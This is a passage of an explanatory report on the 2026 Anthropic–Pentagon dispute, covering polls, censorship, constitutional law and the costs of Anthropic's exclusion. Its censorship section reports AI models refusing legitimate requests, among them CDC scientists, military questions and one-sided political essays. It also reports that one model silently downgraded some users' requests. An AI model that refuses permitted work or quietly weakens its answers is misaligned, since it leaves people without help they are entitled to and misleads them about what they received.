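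A published ban on two uses also gives a company much less power than a place in the chain of command would. Wiblin notes that under the contract Anthropic could not suddenly cut the military off, even if it strongly objected to the military's actions. Borderline cases like those Luckey raises would still arise, but a contract can name a court or an arbitrator to decide them, so the company's interpretation need not prevail. Handling exceptions by telephone, if Anthropic did propose that, is much harder to defend.

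Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome a contractual ban as protection against a less scrupulous successor. The protection would be weak, since the successor could end the contract, but ending it would take time and attract attention.

Makers also tend to know the faults of their products. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security practitioners, quotes one respondent as saying that policymakers depend on industry voices and have "no independent capacity for evaluation". The theologians contrast Claude with Waymo's self-driving cars, which Waymo expects to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. A developer that cannot show a similar safety advantage when its AI chooses targets has good reason to say so.

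AI companies bear some responsibility for the government's expectations. Some experts blame years of industry marketing for persuading the government to use AI in high-stakes work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026). A company that helped oversell the technology has a particular duty to correct that impression. But knowing a product's faults justifies a warning more than a ban, because the Pentagon knows more about the battle and the alternatives. It also does little to justify the ban on surveillance, since much of the danger there is that Claude might work very well.

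Elections do not entitle officials to demand whatever they like from citizens. A group of former senior national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that the government could choose a different product but could not punish Anthropic for its political values, including "conscientious beliefs" about the dangers of certain uses, according to the Society for the Rule of Law. Former secretaries of the armed services also filed a brief objecting to the Pentagon warning other companies away from Anthropic for reasons other than national security, which they called a dangerous step for the military's civilian leaders, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026).

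These former officials have depended on suppliers, so their support deserves some weight. However, they were defending Anthropic against punishment, and they could have done that even if they thought its terms unwise.

The democratic authority of the Pentagon's demand is also debatable. Birchtree, a personal blog, points out that Hegseth was not enforcing any act of Congress, and says that Congress has passed "zero laws" on the military use of AI. That is an exaggeration, since Congress requires reports on autonomous weapons, but no statute required developers to accept an "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth's memorandum had some democratic authority because an elected president appointed him. A statute passed after open debate would have much more, and a company that defied it would be in a far weaker moral position than Anthropic was.

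The Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy group that accuses the Pentagon of using Claude to commit war crimes, said in a statement about the case that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon gets to define for itself the safe or lawful use of AI in targeting. Legally, this is hard to dispute. But courts rarely examine a target before a strike, so in practice somebody else has to decide first.

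### How much depends on the number of suppliers?

By May 2026 the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks. Anthropic's bans could therefore delay the Pentagon but not stop it from attempting either prohibited use with another company's model, so they took little authority away from it.

The democratic authority objection would be much stronger if only one company could build a capable model, or if every leading developer refused the same use. A private ban would then work like a law nobody voted for. Developers' freedom to decline would also be weaker, because people expect more of the only doctor on an island than of one among fifty in a city. The government could respond by forcing developers to supply a model under a statute such as the Defense Production Act. That would be a serious imposition, but Congress wrote the Act and a court could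 review its use.

The other replies depend less on competition. An unreliable weapon is just as unreliable if only one company makes it, and the rule against punishing speech protects monopolists too. The number of buyers also matters. An American developer has no comparable customer to replace the Pentagon, so the threat of losing that business already gives the government a lot of leverage.

### A company with unwelcome values

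Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal share its views on surveillance and weapons. But a developer with devout owners might stop military hospitals from using its model for anything connected with abortion, and one run by pacifists might refuse to help with air defence. If Anthropic's supporters would let the government punish those companies, they are defending Anthropic's policy rather than a general right to refuse.

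Isaac Barnes May compares Anthropic's position with religious conscience and cites *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*. In that 2014 case, the Supreme Court let a for-profit company with religious owners exclude some contraceptives from its employees' health insurance. Many people presumably approve of one company and not the other. Anthropic's claim was more modest, because Hobby Lobby wanted an exemption from a legal duty, at some cost to its employees, while Anthropic only declined to sell on certain terms.

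According to the legal directory Chambers (2026), the Freedom Economy Business Association and a group of values-based investors made a similar argument in court. They said that punishing Anthropic for its policy views threatens anyone who invests based on a company's values. That would include Christian funds as well as environmental ones.

The freedom to decline work and the protection against retaliation therefore hold for any company, whatever it believes. A company's appeal to its knowledge of its product holds if the fault it describes is real. The claim that Anthropic was defending democratic values is less useful as a general rule, because almost any company with a cause could make a similar claim. The same test applies to Anthropic's critics. If developers must allow every lawful use, a future president could use a conservative company's model to search purchased payment records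 for gun owners, provided no law forbade it, and the company would have no right to object.

### Polls on who should decide

Pollsters asked Americans versions of this question several times in early 2026. Morning Consult ran its *Flash Survey* (2026) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, on 25 February, the day before Amodei's public refusal. YouGov (2026) ran a poll with *The Economist* in March. Two advocacy groups also published March polls: Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) and Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). Change Research and the market research firm EMI Research Solutions (2026) also asked about it.

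| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 1,976 adults | Should companies be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or have to give the military full access? | 53% allow restrictions, 29% full access |
| YouGov | Should AI companies be able to restrict military use of their tools, or should the military use them any way it wants? | 44% companies may restrict, 25% any way the military wants |
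| Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses the two prohibited uses? | 41% negotiate limits or safeguards, 16% ban it from doing business in the US, 12% require it to allow them, 31% not sure |
| Change Research, 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes? | 42% the company decides, 23% compromise, 17% the military may use it regardless |
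| Demand Progress, 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access? | 53% no for military operations, 66% no for analysing citizens' personal data |
| EMI Research Solutions | Do you support AI companies limiting government or military use? | 47% support, 20% oppose |

All of these polls found at least as much support for some kind of limit as for unrestricted military access, but the gap depended on the wording. Morning Consult found that 67 per cent of adults thought technology companies had a responsibility to set limits even if the government disagreed. Support fell to 53 per cent when the alternative was full military access for national security, and among Republicans it fell from 65 to 43 per cent.

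The poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation did not offer the option that both sides in court accept as lawful, which is for the government to accept the company's refusal and buy from someone else. Some of the 41 per cent who chose negotiation might have preferred that. Change Research also asked people to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth, and Anthropic led by 47 to 31 per cent. But the pollster had told them that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse, which is how Anthropic would describe them.

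Opinion divided sharply by party in most of the March polling. In YouGov's poll, Democrats supported the companies by 64 to 10 per cent, while Republicans supported the military by 47 to 24. Morning Consult's higher figure for Republicans came from a poll taken two days before Trump denounced Anthropic. The questions differed, but some Republicans may have changed their minds because of his statement.

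EMI, by contrast, found almost no difference between the parties. It also found more support for limits among men than women, while Change Research found the reverse. Support in EMI's results ranged from 36 to 52 per cent depending on the respondents' panel, so gaps of a few points between polls mean very little.

People seem to like the limits, but that does not mean they trust the companies. 79 per cent of Morning Consult's respondents said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 14 per cent chose AI companies, 14 per cent the military and 22 per cent an independent scientific or ethics board. Voters regard Big Tech as a greater threat to the country than big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*.

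Wiblin cites the YouGov result against Luckey and asks how democratic it is to deny people what they want. The polls cannot prove that doing so is undemocratic, because elected governments may lawfully do unpopular things, and 56 per cent of Morning Consult's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Still, the results weaken Hegseth's claim to speak for the American people on this question. Many of the Change Research respondents who rejected all the listed answers wanted Congress to oversee the matter.

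## Do safety restrictions amount to censorship?

People use the word "censorship" in two ways. In American constitutional law, only a government can censor, because the First Amendment restricts the government and leaves private companies free to decide what they publish. In ordinary speech, people also accuse a company of censorship when it controls a channel that many others depend on and uses it to stop them from saying or learning something. Critics of AI developers usually mean this looser sense, while Anthropic's defenders accuse the Pentagon of censorship in the constitutional sense.

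### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, found that Claude would not answer some of their prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California attributed this to the CDC's use of the ordinary commercial model, which treated its scientists like any other member of the public. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to let the agency use Claude in a way that suited its mission and expertise. During its later talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic described the issue as "now almost resolved".

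Judge Lin's account does not describe the prompts. The conflict probably arose because the CDC studies dangerous germs and developers are especially strict about anything that might help someone make a biological weapon.

If so, Anthropic did not object to anything the CDC wanted to say or learn. Its model could not distinguish a government virologist from a stranger, and Anthropic fixed the problem once it knew who was asking. That is hard to call censorship, even in the loose sense. But the remedy depended on the customer's importance. A federal agency has suppliers who will raise the problem with Anthropic, while a graduate student with the same question may just be refused.

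### How often do models refuse legitimate requests?

Researchers measure over-refusal by asking harmless questions that look harmful. A typical one is how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that reacts to the verb rather than the meaning of the question will refuse to answer.

The largest test of this kind is OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues presented in 2025. They used language models to write 80,000 harmless prompts that seem unsafe, in ten categories that models often reject, and picked out about 1,000 that models were especially likely to refuse. They added 600 harmful prompts, so that a model could not score well by answering everything, and tested 32 models from eight families. The models that refused the most harmful prompts also tended to refuse the most harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9 (1 would mean that the two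 rankings matched exactly).

OR-Bench is a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because its prompts were chosen to provoke one. Tests on real traffic give much lower figures. In January 2025 Anthropic's researchers published results for a pair of classifiers, filters that run alongside a model, built to stop people extracting information about chemical and biological weapons. Of 10,000 artificial attempts to get past the model's refusals, 86 per cent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A year later the company reported that a newer version refused only 0.05 per cent of real traffic. These are a developer's figures for its own product, but they suggest that the link between caution and over-refusal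 in OR-Bench is not inevitable.

Military questions are a harder case. In 2026 EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for soldiers, published a test of legitimate questions from military work, written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Such work often involves violence, terrorism and weapons. The company tested 31 public models and three military ones. The highest rate of outright refusal was about 98 per cent. Some models also deflected, replying without really answering, at rates of up to about 21 per cent.

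EdgeRunner sells an alternative to the models that did badly, so it had a reason to write questions they would do badly on. The 98 per cent figure is for the worst model, not the typical one, and the Pentagon does not use public models on classified networks. Even so, a medic or an intelligence analyst who tried one of the stricter models would find it nearly useless. The result makes it easier to understand why a Pentagon document, which nobody admits to having signed, called for "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI.

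#### Why a small error rate can block many innocent people

Suppose 10,000 people each send a model one request, 20 of them mean harm, and a filter blocks 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. It stops 18 of the 20 people who mean harm and about 100 of the other 9,980. The filter classifies 99 per cent of all requests correctly, but about 85 per cent of the people it blocks meant no harm.

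This happens because legitimate requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small share of the legitimate requests is a large number. The table repeats the calculation using the two rates from Anthropic's tests, with every extra refusal counted as a mistake. The other numbers are still invented.

| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Legitimate people blocked | Harmful people blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
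|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| 0.38% | 38 | 18 | 68% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 18 | 22% |

A developer could defend even the top row if the harm were bad enough. A hundred people might each lose an hour looking something up elsewhere, but one person with working instructions for causing a plague might kill thousands. The same defence fails for a filter against rude jokes, because its 18 successes prevent very little harm.

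The averages also don't show who is wrongly blocked. Most people never ask about viruses, so a filter against biological weapons will rarely affect them. But the five people wrongly blocked in the last row might all work in the same laboratory. The filter would then fail them every day, while a developer that looked only at the overall error rate would conclude that it was working well.

### Do the models lean politically?

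A model can answer every question and still slant its answers, so tests of refusal miss much of what conservatives complain about. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant by asking more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models, made by eight companies, to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a leftward slant, though Democrats saw less of it.

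This is good evidence that ordinary people, not only Republicans, see a slant, but weaker evidence that the answers were wrong. If one party's voters are more often mistaken about some fact, an accurate answer will seem partisan to them. The study measured how people perceived the answers, so a model could improve its score by being vaguer.

Anthropic tried a different method in November 2025. It wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and had a Claude model grade whether both prompts in each pair were treated equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's own two models scored 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. The results deserve suspicion because Anthropic was grading its own models against competitors', although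 two competitors did score higher. Anthropic's models also refused more often than Grok, in 3 to 5 per cent of cases compared with almost none.

OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, using about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in several ways from neutral to heavily loaded. Its newest models were close to objective on neutral questions but less so when the wording was emotional. Loaded questions from the left reduced their objectivity more than loaded questions from the right. The company estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers to users showed political bias.

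The results can be reconciled because the public judged single answers to contested questions, while the companies checked for equal treatment or for particular faults, such as a model presenting an opinion as its own. A model can write two equally good essays for opposing sides and still lean left when asked an open question. The figures show that slant existed and that developers can reduce it, but they are weak evidence about the models on sale in December 2026 because all the tested models have since been replaced.

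### The complaint that a few companies decide what people may ask

Free-expression researchers object less to individual refusals than to developers' power to impose them. In 2024 Jacob Mchangama and Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, gave six popular chatbots 140 prompts on controversial subjects. The chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of them. None would write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sports tournaments, though most would write one in favour. The researchers also found that the companies' rules on hate speech and misinformation were vague and went well beyond the restrictions that international human rights law allows governments to impose.

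The sports example is much more troubling than a refusal to discuss making nerve gas, because an opinion about swimming doesn't help anyone carry out a chemical attack, and legislators were debating the question at the time. A developer that helps one side and refuses the other takes a side in that debate. If it gives "safety" as the reason, it makes the word less credible when it is needed to justify other refusals.

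The officials behind the federal neutrality rules make a similar argument about accuracy. President Trump wrote in the White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) that because AI will play "a critical role" in how Americans learn, get information and manage their daily lives, an agenda built into a model can distort what they know. He defines diversity, equity and inclusion in AI to include "the suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex". Republicans had complained for years that online platforms suppressed conservatives, and Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* describes the order as one attempt to bring AI companies into line.

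In February, Michael applied the complaint to Claude, attacking its written constitution as a corporate scheme to impose Anthropic's values on Americans, according to Fortune (2026). This misdescribes the document, which Anthropic uses to train a product that nobody has to buy. But his complaint has some basis, because a few hundred unelected people at a few companies write the rules for how AI models answer more than a billion people.

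How serious a chatbot's refusal is depends on the alternatives. A writer whose article is rejected by one newspaper can try another newspaper, and a chatbot's user can likewise try a competitor, an open-weight model or a library. The refusal doesn't suppress the information everywhere, as a government ban tries to do. Refusals are more worrying if all the leading developers refuse the same questions, or if people stop using other sources. In the 2024 test, all six chatbots refused to write the same post, so switching among them would not have helped someone who wanted it written.

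### Developers' rules against needless caution

Developers say they do not want these refusals either. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, counts an unhelpful answer as a loss, even when it is justified. It lists habits Claude should avoid, including refusing a reasonable request because of an unlikely harm, adding needless warnings, assuming bad intentions on thin evidence, and "lecturing or moralizing when no one asked".

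Anthropic also asks Claude to imagine all the people who might plausibly send a particular message and choose the response that would work best for the whole group. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do serious harm, and grant others even if most senders meant harm, because the answer could do little damage. The same reasoning, used in the invented example above, explains why a developer might accept a hundred mistakes to stop one biological weapon but should not accept them to stop a rude joke.

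Anthropic wants Claude to handle politics somewhat like a civil servant who serves people of every party. Claude should give balanced information, make the best case for a view when asked, avoid loaded words, and by default keep its own opinions on the most heated subjects to itself. The company adds that this does not excuse false balance where the facts are clear.

In a comparable public document, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to assume that users mean well and to have no agenda of their own. No topic is off limits in itself, but some content is still barred, such as detailed help with weapons of mass destruction. When a model has to refuse, it should do so briefly and without preaching. In 2025 OpenAI also began training its models to give as much of an answer as is safe. A student who asks how a nerve agent works could then get an explanation of its effects on the body, but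 not instructions for making it.

These rules answer the charge that developers think refusing is always the safe choice, but they do not show that the models comply. The companies write the rules, train the models and run most of the tests, and a user who is lectured despite the constitution has nowhere to appeal. The rules also do not cover the filters around the model. A classifier that scores text for danger cannot apply a rule against moralising or weigh the interests of a thousand imagined users.

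In June 2026, users objected that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, was downgrading some of their requests without telling them, and the company changed course, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic justified the restrictions partly on national security grounds, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own chips. It also said the restrictions did not affect the great majority of programming and machine learning work.

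Those aims may have been sound, but secrecy made the restriction worse. Users who are refused know to look elsewhere, but they may rely on an answer if they don't know it has been weakened. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to pass off a watered-down answer as its best work, and counts doing so as dishonest. The company can hardly justify exempting its own systems from that standard. The episode also complicates Michael's picture of a company imposing private values, since Anthropic was limiting its customers to protect an American advantage that the government wants to keep.

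### Does the First Amendment protect a model's answers?

Anthropic's supporters answer the charge of censorship by arguing that the developer is the speaker, and that the government is the censor when it tries to change what the developer's model will say. If they are right, a developer that trains its model to decline a request is like an editor who declines an article.

The fullest statement of this argument is FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which the free speech group filed in Lin's court with the libertarian Cato Institute, the digital rights group EFF and two other organisations. Anthropic's staff choose what Claude learns from and write the principles it follows, and Claude's answers change when those principles change. From this, FIRE concludes that the company's safeguards are expressive choices, and that forcing the company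 to remove them would be compelled speech, like making schoolchildren salute the flag. EFF wrote more simply that the government may not coerce a private company into rewriting its code.

FIRE relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. FIRE reasons that the government cannot make a developer drop its safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper what to print.

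The comparison is persuasive for much of what Claude does. If Congress required every chatbot to praise the president, it would obviously violate someone's rights, perhaps the developer's or perhaps the users', since the First Amendment also protects the freedom to receive information.

But *Moody* does not fully support FIRE's argument. The Court did not rule on algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to a language model. FIRE also quotes a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling that compared some algorithms with "traditional media curated by human editors". But that court thought each algorithm would have to be judged individually, and it largely allowed California to enforce the disputed law.

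In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was more doubtful that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The mother of a boy who had killed himself was suing Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had talked to at length, and the company argued that the output was protected speech. Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that it was speech at all, because the company had not explained to her satisfaction why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

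Anthropic has a better argument than most developers because it writes down its principles and trains its model to follow them, so it can point to a human judgment behind a refusal. This is harder when the refusal is an accident. Anthropic did not intend to tell the CDC anything, so it would be odd to treat those refusals as its message.

#### Answers that do something

FIRE's compelled speech theory is strained in one of its own examples, in which the Pentagon has Claude read intelligence, choose targets, match them to weapons and launch the strikes. FIRE calls a demand for this compelled speech because Claude would have to express ideas that Anthropic does not wish to express. But launching a missile expresses little, and the serious complaint of the people it would hit is about the danger to their lives, which is not a First Amendment issue.

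*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) helps to separate the two kinds of output. Two mushroom pickers fell badly ill after relying on an encyclopaedia, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a defective product. It distinguished the book, which people read for its ideas, from the charts pilots use to land aircraft. It compared those charts to a compass because pilots use them as instruments.

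Claude's output resembles the encyclopaedia when it explains the arguments about autonomous weapons to a student, and the chart when it ranks radar sites for a drone. The government has a much stronger interest in making sure the chart works than in editing the encyclopaedia. A rule that treated all of Claude's output as speech, or none of it, would get one of these cases wrong.

FIRE also argues that national security does not lower the constitutional standard, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court applied a demanding test in that case but ruled for the government, upholding a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, even about peaceful activities.

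Neither court in Anthropic's litigation has had to decide these questions. In its complaint, quoted by Reason (2026), Anthropic asserted a right to express its views "about the limitations of its own AI services". That claim concerns what Amodei says and does not depend on whether Claude's words are speech. Lin ruled for the company on that basis and expressly did not decide its separate claim of viewpoint discrimination by the government. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Judge Henderson did not reach the question.

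Developers should perhaps be careful about wanting FIRE to win its broader argument that every training choice is protected speech. If courts accepted it, a law requiring models to refuse help with biological weapons would also regulate speech, and developers could challenge it. A court might well uphold such a law because the danger is so great, but it would be less likely to uphold milder safety rules, some of which Anthropic has campaigned for.

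### May the government buy only neutral answers?

A government has to choose what it buys, which means preferring some content to other content. A state school that buys one biology textbook rejects all the others without censoring their authors. The Supreme Court has set the limits of this freedom to choose mostly in cases about grants.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a rule that barred clinics from counseling patients about abortion within government-funded family planning projects. Doctors said the rule controlled their speech. The Court reasoned that the government may fund one activity without funding another. A clinic could still discuss abortion outside the project if it kept that work physically and financially separate.

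The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress was paying private groups to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, and required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups worked with prostitutes and feared the policy would drive them away. The Court struck the condition down by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from those that use the money to control what the recipient says outside it. He put this condition in the second category, because a group could not profess a belief in its government-funded work and then disown it elsewhere. He admitted that the line was hardly clear, because officials can always define a programme to include the condition.

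If the Department of Veterans Affairs buys a chatbot to answer questions about pensions, it may require answers without political commentary, as in *Rust*, because it is deciding what its own chatbot will tell veterans. If it also required the developer to remove political commentary from the version it sells to the public, or to stop publishing essays about autonomous weapons, it would be using its money to control speech outside the contract, which the Court forbade in 2013.

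The federal neutrality rules are mostly permitted. They govern what agencies buy, and Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate how privately sold models work. Few doubt that an agency may want accurate software.

A developer often trains one model for everyone, so if it cannot afford a separate version for the federal government, it may give the public the version the government prefers. A court would probably still apply *Rust*, which accepted that a clinic might have to pay for separate premises. But a very large customer can shape what everyone else reads without regulating anyone. Each time the General Services Administration scaled back its clause, described earlier, this became less likely.

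The order is also less neutral than the name it gives its principle suggests. Axios reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it was mainly aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion. That alone probably does not make it unlawful. The government was taking a side in *Rust*, and in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) the Court allowed a vague instruction to consider "decency" when awarding arts grants. It reasoned that vagueness is less dangerous when the government is a patron than when it threatens people with punishment. A supplier that loses a sale because an official dislikes one answer about racism may have been treated foolishly and still have no constitutional claim.

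Anthropic would have a much better claim if an official had rejected Claude because he disliked the politics of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. FIRE addresses this in a footnote citing *Umbehr* (1996), a case about an outspoken rubbish haulier. The government may not deny someone a benefit for exercising free speech, even if the person had no right to the benefit. So an agency can reject Claude over the output it gets when using the model, but not over Amodei's comments in a newspaper.

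### When does a customer become a censor?

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" was a purchasing preference about what the military could do with a product on its own systems. Anthropic remained free to sell a restricted Claude to everyone else and to keep criticising autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon had simply bought from OpenAI when Anthropic refused, Anthropic would have had little basis for a First Amendment complaint. FIRE thinks even a simple termination would have been suspect because of the officials' hostility, but that would be true only if they had ended the contract because of that hostility and not because Anthropic refused the clause.

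The measures that followed went beyond the Pentagon's choice of what software to buy. A ban on the company at every agency, and an order to contractors to stop dealing with it, take away business unrelated to the Pentagon's own software. FIRE compares this with *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015). A sheriff in Chicago who disliked Backpage's adult advertisements had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost, so he pressed credit card companies to cut Backpage off. The federal appeals court there ordered him to stop, because an official may not use threats against third parties to silence someone he cannot lawfully silence himself. Hegseth's order similarly put pressure on third parties, the contractors, to cut off the company.

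The Supreme Court took a similar view in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the NRA. Lin cited it against the government's claim that a dispute about business terms cannot involve speech. A defence secretary can attack a company's opinions by putting pressure on its customers, just as a regulator can attack a group's opinions by putting pressure on its insurers.

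Michael's account of the designation helps Anthropic more than he can have intended. In a television interview after the company sued, he objected to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution". He said such a model would "pollute the supply chain" and leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armour. He added that this was "really where the supply chain risk designation came from", as quoted in BroBible's *Defense Department Official Lays Waste To Claude AI As Supply Chain Risk*.

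Michael's account of the motive does not match the D.C. Circuit's explanation, which was that Anthropic had refused a contract term. If he was right, and if FIRE is right that training choices are expression, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because of the values it had expressed in its product. The government could reply that body armour is a practical matter, and that it may reject a tool that works badly whatever the maker's reasons. That would be a good reply if the Pentagon had shown that Claude's constitution made Claude perform worse. Michael instead inferred the defect from the values, and the only refusals that Lin's record describes in any detail came from the CDC's commercial model, which soldiers were not using.

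## What has the exclusion cost, and what other arrangements are proposed?

Most published figures for the exclusion's cost are forecasts that Anthropic and its supporters made in the spring. Judge Lin suspended the broadest measures on 26 March, a month after Hegseth announced them, so those forecasts were never fully tested.

### Anthropic's business

Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that it expected to lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It expected its total 2026 revenue to be "multiple billions of dollars" lower. For both estimates, it assumed that the measures would take full effect and that it could do no business with any federal agency or defence contractor.

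Amodei (2026) had given customers a calmer account on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, writing that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected because it applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. His account is compatible with the forecast, because he was describing the designation letter and the forecast also covered Hegseth's much broader order. But neither account is neutral, since Anthropic wanted to reassure its customers and to show the judge that it was being harmed.

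Anthropic's losses before the injunction were modest. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to ask what the measures meant for them, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Lin's account of the facts describes no other specific customer switching, and many of the worried customers may have stayed.

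Civilian agencies began cutting ties with Anthropic within days. Internal messages at the State Department included an instruction "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent the company stop-work orders, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude. Lin's injunction let these agencies resume work with Anthropic, and the General Services Administration now offers them Claude at a discount.

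Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, although growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The Pentagon agreement of July 2025 was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter, which is roughly 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. All its government contracts together bring in less than 1 per cent of annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The government could therefore do much less damage by withdrawing its own business than by frightening private companies, as Hegseth's order to contractors threatened to do until Lin blocked it.

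#### The stock market listing

In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic described the dispute as a continuing danger. It warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A defence contractor, for example, might want the right to end its contract without penalty if the government widened its ban. Anthropic also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", in a passage that Stanciuc (2026) quotes in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

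These warnings are weak evidence of actual harm. Lawyers write them partly to protect a company from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't warned, so the warnings tend to list every possible risk. Anthropic's took up about 94 of roughly 300 pages and included the possible destruction of humanity.

Despite the dispute, Anthropic proposed on 10 November to sell 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in all, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company made that estimate before selling any shares, so it is evidence of what Anthropic expected, not of what investors thought. But Anthropic is unlikely to have tried to raise so much if it believed the designation had frightened buyers away.

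New shareholders would find it difficult to press Anthropic to sign the "any lawful use" clause and win back the military's business. The founders jointly control a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' profits against the interests of others affected by its conduct.

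### Contractors

Companies that build products for the Pentagon had a more immediate problem, because many had used Claude in their work without selling it. Four trade associations told the D.C. Circuit in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that their members use Claude to write code, test products against government security standards and look for vulnerabilities. Under the purchasing rules, an exclusion covers anything a contractor uses to perform the contract. A firm that used Claude to write part of a logistics program two years ago may no longer know which lines Claude wrote, and even if it knows, it may not be able to remove them.

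The Pentagon's March removal order told contracting officers to notify contractors within 30 days, and gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied. But TechNet reported that some officers wanted contractors to start within days or weeks. Replacing Claude would take at least six months in some cases, and many TechNet members had found no workable substitute for some tasks. Contractors also did not know how broadly Hegseth's order applied. A cloud company that hosted Claude alongside dozens of other models could not tell whether it had to remove Claude for customers who had nothing to do with the government.

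Lin has since answered that last question by striking down Hegseth's order, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling raised another. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", whatever the supplier's motive, as CCIA pointed out. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that, under that reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon thought unreasonable would count as a certain risk rather than a possible one. A firm whose mapping software locks out users beyond the number the customer has paid for might qualify. It would fit Henderson's description better than Anthropic does, because Anthropic cannot enforce its usage policy on Pentagon systems.

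The associations gave no total for their members' costs and named no company that had lost a contract. Parts of their brief repeat, word for word, a passage Lin quoted from a trade association brief in the California case, so the two briefs should not count as independent evidence. Still, their account of the work involved is plausible, and the government's six-month deadline suggests that it did not think the job was easy either.

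The associations in California also told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. That fear may be why companies let their associations speak for them. It is hard to be sure, because even before this dispute, trade associations existed partly to say in court what no member wanted to say alone.

### The military

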